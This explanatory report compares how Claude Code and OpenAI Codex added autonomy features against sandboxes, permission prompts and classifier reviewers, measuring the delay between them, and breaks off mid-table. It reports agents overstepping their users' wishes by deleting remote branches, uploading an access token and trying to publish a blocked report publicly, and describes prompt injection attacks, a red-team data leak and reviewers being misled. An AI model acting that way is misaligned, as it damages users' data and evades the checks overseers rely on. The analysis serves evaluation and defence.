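# Competition and the gap between autonomy and permission controls in AI agent products

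## What agent autonomy and agent controls are, and how to measure a gap between them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps using tools, for example by running commands on a computer or operating a web browser. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent asked to "fix this bug" opens files, changes them, runs the program, and tries again if the result is wrong. Companies now sell agents that write software, shop online and send messages for their users.

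Agent products combine autonomy features with control features because an agent's errors can damage files and accounts or lose the user money. An autonomy feature lets an agent do more, or run longer, without a person approving each step. A control feature limits, checks, stops or reverses what the agent does. Critics argue that competition makes companies release autonomy features before the control features that would contain the damage. Comparing release dates can partly test this claim, but only once it is clear what counts as a control and which risk it addresses.

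### One task, step by step

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The model chooses the next action, the tools carry it out, and an ordinary program called the harness runs the loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, are harnesses around a model.

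The model only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one pass through the loop. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness executes the call, adds the output to the text so far, and queries the model again, sometimes hundreds of times for one request. Every action passes through the harness before it runs, so the harness is a natural place for a company to put a check.

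A common small job for a coding agent is to repair a failing test, a test being a short program that checks whether other code behaves as it should. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks the job into six steps, and nearly all of them give the agent some chance to do damage:

1. **Run the tests to see what fails.** Tests are programs, and Claude Code can run any command that the user could. A test that empties a practice database will empty a real one if the settings point there.
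2. **Read the error output.** Reading alters nothing on the disk, but the text now becomes part of what the model works from. If an outsider wrote some of it, it may contain a prompt injection: hidden instructions meant to redirect the agent.
3. **Search for the relevant source files.** A search can also turn up passwords and access keys.
4. **Read those files.** The risk of prompt injection returns, this time from any file in the project, including code that strangers wrote.
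5. **Edit the files.** The agent may break or delete working code. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can go back.
6. **Run the tests again.** The computer now executes code that the agent has just written and that perhaps nobody has read.

Often the agent takes a seventh step and publishes the fix to a shared code repository or a live website. The saved copies can't undo this because they cover only files on the user's machine. Anthropic notes that actions on databases and other remote systems can't be undone this way.

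Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists three incidents from inside the company: an agent deleted remote branches (parallel versions of a project) after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent pursued the user's goal through steps the user would not have approved. It distinguishes overeagerness from honest mistakes about what an action will affect, from prompt injection by an attacker, and from a model pursuing its own goals, which the company said it did not then see in practice.

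### Four kinds of control

A *permission prompt* is a request that the user approve one action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the first step above brings up a box with the command and the description "Run the test suite". The user can approve once, approve all such commands from now on, hand approval over to a second model, or refuse. A prompt can stop any action that the user recognises as wrong, whatever led the agent to attempt it. But prompts take up the user's attention. Work halts until the user answers, and people who see many prompts fall into approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. Many products also have a bypass mode, a setting that turns the prompts off. It is usually nicknamed "YOLO mode", and in Codex the `--yolo` option removes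 both the prompts and the sandbox.

*Allowlists and denylists* name in advance the commands or sites that an agent may use without asking, or may not use at all. A developer who is tired of approving the test command can put it on the allowlist. In Claude Code, a deny rule always overrides an allow rule, even when the allow rule is more specific. Lists need upkeep, and they protect less than they seem to. They match the wording of a command, but the same program can run under a different wording, so Anthropic cautions that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program." Lists work best against the kinds of accidents that somebody has already anticipated.

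A *sandbox* is a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on the files and network an agent can reach. Under the defaults in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex runs on a user's computer can write only inside the current project and have no network access. If a faulty test tries to delete the user's photographs, the operating system blocks the deletion, even if nobody foresaw that fault. The boundary has to cover both files and network because, as Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains, an agent that can read private keys and has an open connection can send those keys away.

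A sandbox can block legitimate work, such as downloading a software library. Docker, a widely used tool for packaging programs, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox. A sandbox also may not cover everything an agent does. Anthropic applies its sandbox to shell commands, but not to the agent's built-in file tools or connected outside services. Codex has a similar limit because, as Bolin points out, outside tools are responsible for their own guardrails.

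With *classifier approval*, a second model, rather than the user, decides whether an action may go ahead. Claude Code's version, auto mode, shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but withholds the agent's own explanations, so that a persuasive one can't influence the decision. The user is interrupted less often, but the classifier adds some delay and computation, and it sometimes allows actions it should block or blocks actions it should allow. In Anthropic's tests, it let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. (With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 10% to 30%.) Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. A quick first stage, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, or about one in twelve.

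### Permission to try and power to reach

Permission rules and sandboxes are different controls, though it is easy to lump them together as "permissions". UT Austin's lecture *Permissions and sandboxing* explains that permission rules determine when an agent must ask, while a sandbox determines what it can touch. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code.

A permission rule acts before a command starts, while a sandbox acts as the command runs. Suppose the user approves the command that runs the tests. The permission rule can't limit what the tests do after that. A sandbox still blocks a write to the user's private folders, even though the user approved the command. But it lets the agent delete every file in the project, which the user might well have refused, because the project lies inside the sandbox's boundary. Classifier approval belongs with the permission rules because it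 changes who approves a command without changing what an approved command can do.

Codex has separate settings for its sandbox and its permission prompts, so a user can have either without the other. Using a sandbox without prompts matters a good deal for the argument about competition, because it means a sandbox can be both a safety measure and a way to sell more autonomy. Once the sandbox is in place, a product can stop asking permission for actions inside it, and Anthropic offers a sandbox mode that does this.

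### Five levels of autonomy

Judging whether a product has become more autonomous requires a scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user. The last column of the table below applies these levels to the failing test.

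| Level | User's role | What the agent does | The failing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the user calls on it | The user hunts for the bug and asks for a suggested line of code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; the user can take over at any time | The agent repairs one file while the user repairs another |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | The agent asks whether the test or the code reflects the intended behaviour |
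| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or before a consequential action | The agent repairs the bug and asks before publishing |
| 5 | Observer | Never asks; the user has a log and an emergency off-switch | The agent repairs the bug and publishes |

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales that grade the agent's task performance or role from those that, like this five-level scale, grade the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces the idea to an older ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work.

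The most important claim here is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A company can make a very capable model consult the user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended. If that is right, a company cannot excuse a jump from level 2 to level 4 by saying that the model got better, because the company chose to have the product consult the user less often.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to carry out intended actions and which grows with the tools an agent has. Approval prompts affect autonomy, while a sandbox mostly affects agency, so adding a sandbox does not necessarily change a product's autonomy level. The level alone is therefore a poor guide to danger. A level 5 agent in a sealed test environment may be safer than a level 4 agent with the user's passwords, particularly if the approver has stopped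 reading the requests. The framework leaves open how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping. A product can also span several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) places browser agents at levels 4 and 5, and some chat products across most of the scale.

### Control lag

Control lag is the time from the release of an autonomy feature to the release of the control that addresses its main risk:

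*control lag = release date of the control − release date of the autonomy feature*

A lag of zero means the two arrived together, and a negative lag means the control came first. Choosing the main risk takes judgment. For an agent that runs commands on a personal computer, the main risk is probably damage to files or a leak of private data, and the matching control is a sandbox. For an agent that shops, it may be an unwanted purchase, and the matching control is a confirmation before payment. Whoever measures the lag should choose the risk and control before looking up the dates, because choosing the control afterwards would let them get almost any lag they like.

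"Release" is ambiguous too, which leads to three versions of the measure:

- **Lag to first availability** ends when some users can turn the control on.
- **Lag to default use** ends when a new user gets the control without changing any setting.
- **Lag to full availability** ends when the control works on every platform and plan that has the autonomy feature.

Suppose a product starts running commands automatically on 1 March. On 1 September the company adds a sandbox that users must turn on themselves, and on 1 March of the next year it makes the sandbox the default. The lag to first availability is 6 months and the lag to default use is 12 months. The company could accurately advertise the first figure even if critics complain, also accurately, about the second. If the sandbox still does not run on Windows, the lag to full availability can only be given as "more than 12 months".

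According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in October 2026 and did not run directly on Windows, so its lag had ended only if measured to first availability. A default can also reach different customers at different times. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and Team plans in August 2026, but Enterprise customers had to opt in until later.

One weakness of the measure is that release dates don't show whether a control works. When Pirch and colleagues tested four popular agents of the OpenClaw type (open-source assistants that run on the user's own machine), several of the protections failed. A company that rushes out a weak sandbox will also score better than one that spends three more months building a sound one.

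Previews also make it unclear which release date to use. Auto mode, for example, began as a research preview for Team users, not a full release, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Dating a control from its preview makes the company look better, while dating an autonomy feature that way makes it look worse. A fair comparison dates both from the same stage of release, or gives both the preview and full release dates.

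Auto mode also shows that some features are hard to classify as either autonomy or control. It is an autonomy feature for a user who has been approving each action by hand, but a control for a user in bypass mode. Anthropic more or less acknowledges this, calling it a substantial improvement on bypass mode and "arguably a regression" from careful manual approval. Any lag involving such a feature depends on which of these users is being considered.

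Finally, measuring a lag does not establish its cause. A six-month lag between a feature and its sandbox is consistent with a company racing its rivals, but a company with no rivals could take just as long because a sandbox needs separate engineering for each operating system.

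## Claude Code: from asking about every action to automatic approval

When Claude Code launched in February 2025, it asked the user to approve nearly every change. Since August 2026, a second model has handled most of those requests by default on individual and Team plans. Anthropic keeps a dated changelog, so most of the lags can be calculated to the day.

### Prompts, and a flag to skip them

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced Claude Code as a limited research preview, "keeping you in the loop at every step." Willison (2025) dates the release to 24 February 2025. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the first version could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because the typical user was a developer who could read and judge a command, but approval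 fatigue appeared within weeks.

Over the next few months, Anthropic expanded what the agent could do and reduced how often it asked the user for approval. The changelog (Anthropic, 2026) gives 2 April 2025 as the date for a keystroke that accepts all file edits automatically, but more than a dozen entries carry that date, so the feature may be slightly older. Commands that use the network became available on 17 April, and the product left preview on 22 May.

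Bypass mode went much further, letting the agent work without asking for permission. A user turns it on by starting Claude Code with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The changelog doesn't record when the flag was introduced. The flag first appears there on 2 June 2025, in a fix for cases where it sometimes didn't work, so bypass mode existed by that date and probably well before.

Anthropic did warn users about the flag. Its *Claude Code*, a guide to good practice published soon after the launch, covers the flag under the heading "Safe YOLO mode" and advises using it in a container without internet access. A container is an isolated environment that holds a program and the files it needs. Anthropic's *Development containers* supplied a ready-made one but warned that a malicious project could still steal whatever the container held. The flag worked just as well without a container,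 though, and users had to set one up themselves.

Claude Code's default mode requires constant attention. Willison says that bypass mode feels like "a completely different product" because the user can leave it to work on a hard problem and do something else.

### The sandbox of October 2025

Anthropic released a sandbox for shell commands on 20 October 2025. Its engineering post, *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), has the same date, which agrees with the changelog, and Willison (2025) quoted the post that day in *Claude Code for web*. A copy of the post on Anthropic's product site is dated 8 October, which would shorten the lag by 12 days, but that copy looks like a draft. It has a placeholder for a link and sentences that run two wordings together.

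Under Anthropic's launch settings, a sandboxed command could write only to the folder where the user had started Claude Code and its subfolders. It could read everything on the computer except certain denied folders. Its network traffic went through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which allowed connections to approved domains and prompted the user about new ones. The operating system applies the same limits to every program the command starts, so a script can't escape them by launching another script.

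Claude Code can act inside this boundary without asking for permission. Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. That figure doesn't measure how many accidents the sandbox prevented, and it comes from Anthropic's own staff, whose projects may suit the sandbox better than most.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025) presented the release as a response to security risks. Willison read it as an acknowledgment that agents in bypass mode are far more valuable than agents that need approval for every step, and that the challenge was to make them safe and convenient to run. Both readings fit Anthropic's draft, which advertises more security and more autonomy in the same sentence.

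The sandbox had several gaps in coverage. Users had to turn it on. In the version that Anthropic documented in October 2026, commands run without the sandbox if a required component is missing, unless the user has set Claude Code to quit instead. The agent may also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. On 30 October 2025, ten days after the launch, Anthropic added a setting that forbids such retries. The original documentation described Windows support as planned, but a year later Windows users still had to run Claude Code inside a Linux environment to use the sandbox.

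On the same day as the sandbox, Anthropic released Claude Code on the web, which runs the agent in a container on Anthropic's servers. As far as Willison could tell, this was the ordinary program running in bypass mode inside the container. Users can give the agent no network access, access to a list of approved domains, or access to a custom list. The web version gave the agent more autonomy than the default on a personal computer, and its main control was in place at launch.

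### How auto mode sorts actions

By March 2026 Anthropic had two ways to reduce approval fatigue, a sandbox and a bypass mode, and was not fully satisfied with either. Anthropic described the sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability has to be configured and some work requires access that the sandbox blocks. Bypass mode needs no maintenance but offers no protection. Auto mode, released as a research preview on 24 March, was meant to be a compromise between the two.

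Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. **Actions that change nothing, or that the user has specifically allowed, go ahead.** These include reading and searching files. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python program, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.
2. **Edits to files inside the project go ahead.** The user can review them later through version control, which records changes to code.
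3. **Everything else goes to the classifier.** This covers shell commands, web requests, connected services and changes to files outside the project.

When the agent fixes a failing test, it can usually find and edit the faulty code without a check, but the classifier reviews the commands that run the tests.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons through the case and decides. The classifier has to assess the action's actual effect and whether the user authorised it. A request to "clean up old branches", for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server, since the user may have meant only the local ones. By default, the classifier treats everything outside the current project's repository as untrusted. A separate check scans the material the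 agent reads and adds a warning if it finds a likely prompt injection.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually keeps working. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer route, and it may ask the user for approval. In one case inside Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if it is running in an automated script with nobody to ask.

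In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had approved. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

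The 17% is the share of overeager actions that get through, not the share of sessions that go wrong. The true share could be higher, because the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may well do worse on those.

Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attack the system. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting, and the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This suggests that the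 classifier did not improve just by memorising Apollo's examples.

### The lags

Auto mode reached customers using Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the first week of June, according to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026). Anthropic made it generally available on 10 July, and it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans on 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most other Claude apps on those plans.

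The table matches each autonomy feature with a control for its main risk.

| Autonomy feature | Control | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands on the user's computer (24 February 2025) | Sandbox available (20 October 2025) | 238 days |
| Shell commands on the user's computer (24 February 2025) | Sandbox on by default | More than 19 months; not yet the default in October 2026 |
| Network commands (17 April 2025) | Sandbox with network limits (20 October 2025) | 186 days |
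| Bypass mode (by 2 June 2025) | Sandbox available (20 October 2025) | At least 140 days |
| Bypass mode (by 2 June 2025) | Auto mode preview (24 March 2026) | At least 295 days |
| Bypass mode (by 2 June 2025) | Auto mode by default (14 August 2026) | At least 438 days |
| Claude Code on native Windows (11 July 2025) | Sandbox on native Windows | More than 14 months; not available in October 2026 |
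| Claude Code on the web (20 October 2025) | Cloud container (20 October 2025) | 0 days |

Some of these numbers depend on choices that Anthropic or its critics could dispute. Counting from the full release in May 2025 instead of the preview cuts the first lag to 151 days. The lags for bypass mode are minimums because its start date is missing from the changelog. Anthropic could also point out that it recommended running bypass mode in a container early on, which would make the lag close to zero for anyone able to set one up.

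Still, the critics' charge broadly fits the version that runs on the user's own computer, though it doesn't fit the web version at all. For nearly eight months, the permission prompt was the local version's main built-in protection, and users were growing tired of it for most of that time.

### Do people read the prompts?

The case for auto mode depends heavily on how badly people review permission prompts. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of these prompts, up from 93% in March.

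These approval rates are weaker evidence of careless review than they seem, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were safe. The rise from 93% to 97% might even mean that newer models propose fewer bad commands. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval before starting work, the same users reject it 39% of the time. This is somewhat better evidence, and it shows that users do push back in some settings, although they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design.

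Many Claude Code users have changed their settings to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

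In Anthropic's usage data on agent autonomy, experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. Anthropic doubts that this form of oversight will keep working, because users have to notice when the agent goes off course, which gets harder as commands become more complicated and people run several agents at once.

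The most direct evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

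The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that they refused. Neither stopped the remaining 110. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The 13.6% rate may not apply to ordinary users. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and they might have approved commands in an obvious test environment that they would refuse at work. They may also have wanted to finish quickly. But knowing that they were being evaluated might have made them more careful. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones each side would have stopped.

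Even if people protecting their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch about 41%, less than half of auto mode's rate. So the experiment is decent evidence that auto mode beats a typical person clicking through prompts, at least for plainly dangerous commands. It provides little evidence of how auto mode compares with a careful reviewer who knows the project well.

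Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because flagged sessions are not a random sample. The result could reverse if auto mode sessions are flagged more often, perhaps because they run longer. For example, if there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, with 100 flagged under manual approval and 300 under auto mode, the percentages above would give about 6 harmful sessions under manual approval and 7 under auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different projects or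 habits.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of this research, including a prompt injection test that also covered OpenAI's Codex. It published the August results in the post announcing the new default. The findings are still worth considering, and the company did publish unflattering numbers such as the 17% miss rate. But an independent repeat of the tester experiment, with developers working on their own projects, would be more useful than another internal comparison.

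### Willison's case for a sandbox by default

On the day auto mode came out, Willison objected to relying on a model for protection. A classifier is non-deterministic, so it may give different answers to similar cases, and nobody can be sure it will block a particular attack. A sandbox applies fixed rules, so if it forbids connections to unknown servers, those connections fail however persuasive the hidden instructions are. Willison therefore wanted coding agents to run by default in a robust sandbox that restricts both files and network connections. He also noted that auto mode's default rules would not have stopped a kind of attack that was in the news that morning.

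Willison likes bypass mode and uses it for his own projects. He thinks a hard limit on what the agent can reach makes it reasonable to stop asking for permission. In October 2025, he called this kind of sandboxing the only approach to safety that felt credible to him.

Anthropic agrees with much of this. When it announced auto mode, it still recommended isolated environments, and its later account of containment describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one." The account also advises companies to limit the agent's environment before steering the model's behaviour. Willison (2026) called the account "fantastic".

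An Anthropic security exercise supports the same conclusion. In February 2026, before auto mode came out, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code malicious instructions, and the agent leaked the target data in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented the leaks, because a classifier that checks actions against the user's wishes finds no mismatch when the instructions come from the user.

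When both controls are on, the sandbox limits what a command can reach, and the classifier reviews requests to contact a new domain or to rerun a command outside the sandbox. The sandbox reduces the damage from a classifier mistake, unless the mistake is to let a command out of the sandbox.

But this only answers part of Willison's objection, which was about defaults. In October 2026 auto mode was on by default for many users, and the sandbox was off by default for everyone. A new user on an individual plan therefore got auto mode without a sandbox, even though Anthropic says auto mode can't replace one. Anthropic has a practical reason for leaving the sandbox off, since a sandbox that breaks ordinary work may lead people to use bypass mode instead. That reason would be stronger if Anthropic had shown that a sandbox with looser default settings causes the same problem.

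### A control for some users and more autonomy for others

Auto mode adds a check for users in bypass mode and removes one for users who approved each action by hand. For users who relied on manual approval but had very broad allow rules, it stops asking about most actions but starts reviewing commands that used to run without review.

The August change of default probably affected people on manual approval the most. Users who had never chosen a mode went from manual approval to auto mode. Those who had set a different default, including bypass mode, kept it, although some saw a one-time prompt offering the switch. Yet in March Anthropic had said auto mode was mainly for people who were skipping permissions altogether and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort.

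Between March and August, Anthropic improved the classifier and also changed the standard it compared auto mode with. In March the standard was a person who approves every action carefully, and Anthropic admitted that auto mode might be worse. In August it found auto mode better than the average person. Both statements can be true, in which case the new default is an improvement for most users and a loss for the careful minority, who can switch back with a keystroke. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when the agent changes important live systems.

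Anthropic has continued to both tighten and loosen these modes. On 6 November 2026, it tightened auto mode for some users who turn off data sharing. Claude Code now asks these users for approval, or refuses, when Anthropic's servers can't check an action. Three days later, Anthropic began letting small extensions that the agent writes for Claude Code turn on without approval in auto mode and bypass mode. Bypass mode no longer skips every check. The user's deny rules still apply, and Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026) reports that a few more actions began to require approval on 16 November.

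There is less evidence to support the October extension to other Claude apps, including Claude Cowork for office work. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the published data come only from Claude Code. Permission prompts are of little use to people who can't read shell commands, so these people may gain more from an automatic check than developers do. They are also less likely to notice when the classifier approves an action it should have blocked.

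## OpenAI Codex: a sandbox at launch, then wider access

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is the main counterexample to the critics' charge. OpenAI released the command-line version on 16 April 2025, 51 days after Claude Code. On a Mac, its most autonomous mode ran inside a sandbox at launch, whereas Claude Code got one six months later. OpenAI's record on Linux and Windows is weaker, and it has since added several ways to give the agent more access.

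### Three modes at launch

In an early README, the introductory page that accompanies a program's code, OpenAI described three modes:

- **Suggest**, the default, let Codex read the project's files. The user had to approve every edit and almost every command.
- **Auto Edit** let Codex change files as well, but the user still approved commands.
- **Full Auto** let Codex change files and run commands without asking. The commands had no network access and could write only to the project folder and temporary files.

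In the failing test example, a user in Suggest mode would have to approve both the repair and each test run. A user in Auto Edit would have to approve only the test runs, and a user in Full Auto wouldn't have to approve anything. A bad command in Full Auto could still wreck the project, so Codex warned users if version control wasn't tracking the folder.

On a Mac, the control lag was zero, even when measured to the point where the control was on by default, because Full Auto launched with its sandbox switched on. OpenAI also held back one autonomy feature to wait for more safeguards, the reverse of the order critics describe. It planned to let users list commands that could run with network access, but only "once we're confident in additional safeguards."

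Codex had no default sandbox on Linux. OpenAI recommended running it in a Docker container and supplied a script that set one up with a firewall blocking all connections except those to OpenAI. Windows users had to run Codex inside a Linux environment. On launch day, Willison (2025, *openai/codex*) searched the code and found a sandbox for macOS but no evidence of one for other systems. OpenAI's promise in the README that Full Auto cut off the network for every command therefore seems to have held on Linux only for people who set up the container.

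### Two settings in place of three modes

Each launch mode set both when Codex had to ask for approval and what its commands could access. OpenAI later split these into a sandbox mode and an approval policy. The sandbox mode can be read-only, limited to writing in the project, or unrestricted. The approval policy can have Codex ask before everything except known-safe reads, ask only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask. A cautious user can now combine a read-only sandbox with no approval prompts, which lets Codex study a project unattended without being able to change it.

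In September 2025, OpenAI simplified Codex's permission modes to read-only, auto and full access. Auto lets Codex edit files and run commands inside the project but requires approval for anything beyond it. Codex recommends auto for folders under version control and read-only for other folders.

By March 2026, the most autonomous of Codex's three launch modes had more or less become the default. In OpenAI's *Codex* documentation from that month, the `--full-auto` flag selects the same settings that a user gets with no flag. The sandbox made this change easier to justify, and OpenAI presents the sandbox as a way to reduce approval fatigue.

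### What OpenAI added later

| Addition | Date | Effect | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud version | May 2025 | More autonomy, inside a container | Agent works offline |
| Internet access in the cloud | June 2025 | Wider access | Off |
| Full access (bypass mode) | By September 2025 | Wider access | Off |
| Native Windows sandbox | Between September 2025 and March 2026 | Tighter control, with fewer prompts | On |
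| Operating other apps on the computer | 16 April 2026 | Wider access | User approves each app |
| Automatic review of approvals | 23 April 2026 | Depends on the user's previous mode | Off |

The cloud version runs on OpenAI's servers, away from the user's files. A setup phase can use the network to install software. The agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access, either in full or for a list of domains. According to OpenAI, the system removes stored passwords and keys before the agent starts, but an agent with internet access could still leak the code it is working on.

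Full access turns off both the sandbox and the prompts, a combination OpenAI marks "not recommended". It also changes how Codex searches the web. Codex normally reads from an index of pages that OpenAI maintains, which reduces its exposure to prompt injection, but under full access it reads live pages. Full access may well be older than September 2025, and the documentation included its nickname flag, `--yolo`, by March 2026.

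Codex's clearest lag was on Windows. When the engineer David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, the Windows version had no sandbox. Wiesen recounts in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that users had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or turn on full access. The March 2026 documentation describes a native Windows sandbox. The early README had offered Windows users only the Linux route, so the lag was under a year. Claude Code's lag on Windows had passed 14 months by October 2026.

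### Automatic review

OpenAI (2026) announced Auto-review as a way for Codex to "work longer with fewer approvals and safer execution." It is a form of classifier approval that applies only when Codex needs to go outside its sandbox, for example to reach a website. The request then goes to a second agent instead of the user, while work inside the sandbox continues as before. The reviewer sees the conversation, the relevant tool results and the proposed action, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. If the reviewer refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex must find a safer route or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, stop Codex's current turn. If the review itself fails, the action doesn't run.

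*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of auto-review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them without approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer allowed 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those 7, and the remaining 3 reached a person.

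The team also tested the reviewer on synthetic dangerous actions. It refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injections that aimed to steal secrets, upload data or run hostile code. When destructive deletions and data tampering were included, the refusal rate for injection-caused actions fell to 90.2%, which the team attributes mainly to cases that were not serious enough to block. The miss rate of about 10% on overeager actions is hard to compare with the 17% Anthropic reported for Claude Code in March, because Anthropic used real incidents and OpenAI used synthetic ones.

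Both companies built their reviewers for similar reasons. Trębacz and colleagues found that prompts frustrated users, who then switched to full access, approved commands they didn't understand, or wrote very broad exceptions. A "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant," because the sandbox keeps the same limits. That description is accurate, but the user still approves far fewer actions than before. Like Claude Code's auto mode, the feature adds a check for some users and removes one for others, though users who switch from full access also regain the sandbox.

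In May 2026, Codex's sandbox was on by default and its reviewer was off, which is roughly the reverse of Claude Code's defaults and closer to what Willison asked for. But a reviewer that checks only actions crossing the sandbox boundary misses whatever goes wrong inside it. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees.

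### Can a product acquire a lag after launch?

The lag between autonomy and permission controls has to be measured separately for each feature and operating system. Codex had no lag on a Mac in April 2025 but had one on Windows a few months later. Full access had existed for at least six months before automatic review gave its users a less drastic way to avoid prompts.

At launch, OpenAI intended to allow network access for particular commands once it had more safeguards. By May 2026, a user could allow it for all sandboxed commands with one setting. Codex also had a proxy that restricts connections to approved domains, but this was a separate setting and off by default, so a user who only turned on network access got unrestricted connections. The lag to the safeguard's first availability had ended, but the lag to its default use had not.

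Codex also moved beyond the commands its original sandbox was built to contain. Exactly a year after the launch, OpenAI announced in *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) that Codex could operate other applications on the user's computer and take on recurring work. A sandbox around commands presumably doesn't confine an application that was already open. The main documented control here is a permission prompt for each app, which goes to the user even when automatic review is on. Scheduled tasks run without prompts if the user's organisation allows it. They keep the user's sandbox settings, so if the user has chosen full access, these tasks run with neither prompts nor a sandbox.

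So exceptions can create a lag in a product that began without one, but so far it has mostly affected people who chose the exceptions. Someone who installed Codex on a Mac in 2026 and kept the default settings still had a sandbox and no network access for commands. OpenAI says it designed Codex's capabilities "alongside the controls organizations need for safe deployment." The Mac and cloud versions support this claim, but the Windows version doesn't.

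### The Trajectory Labs comparison

In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs compared how Codex and Claude Code responded to prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results in August. The test ran 72 scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, 10 times each. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an action that would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data.

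| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
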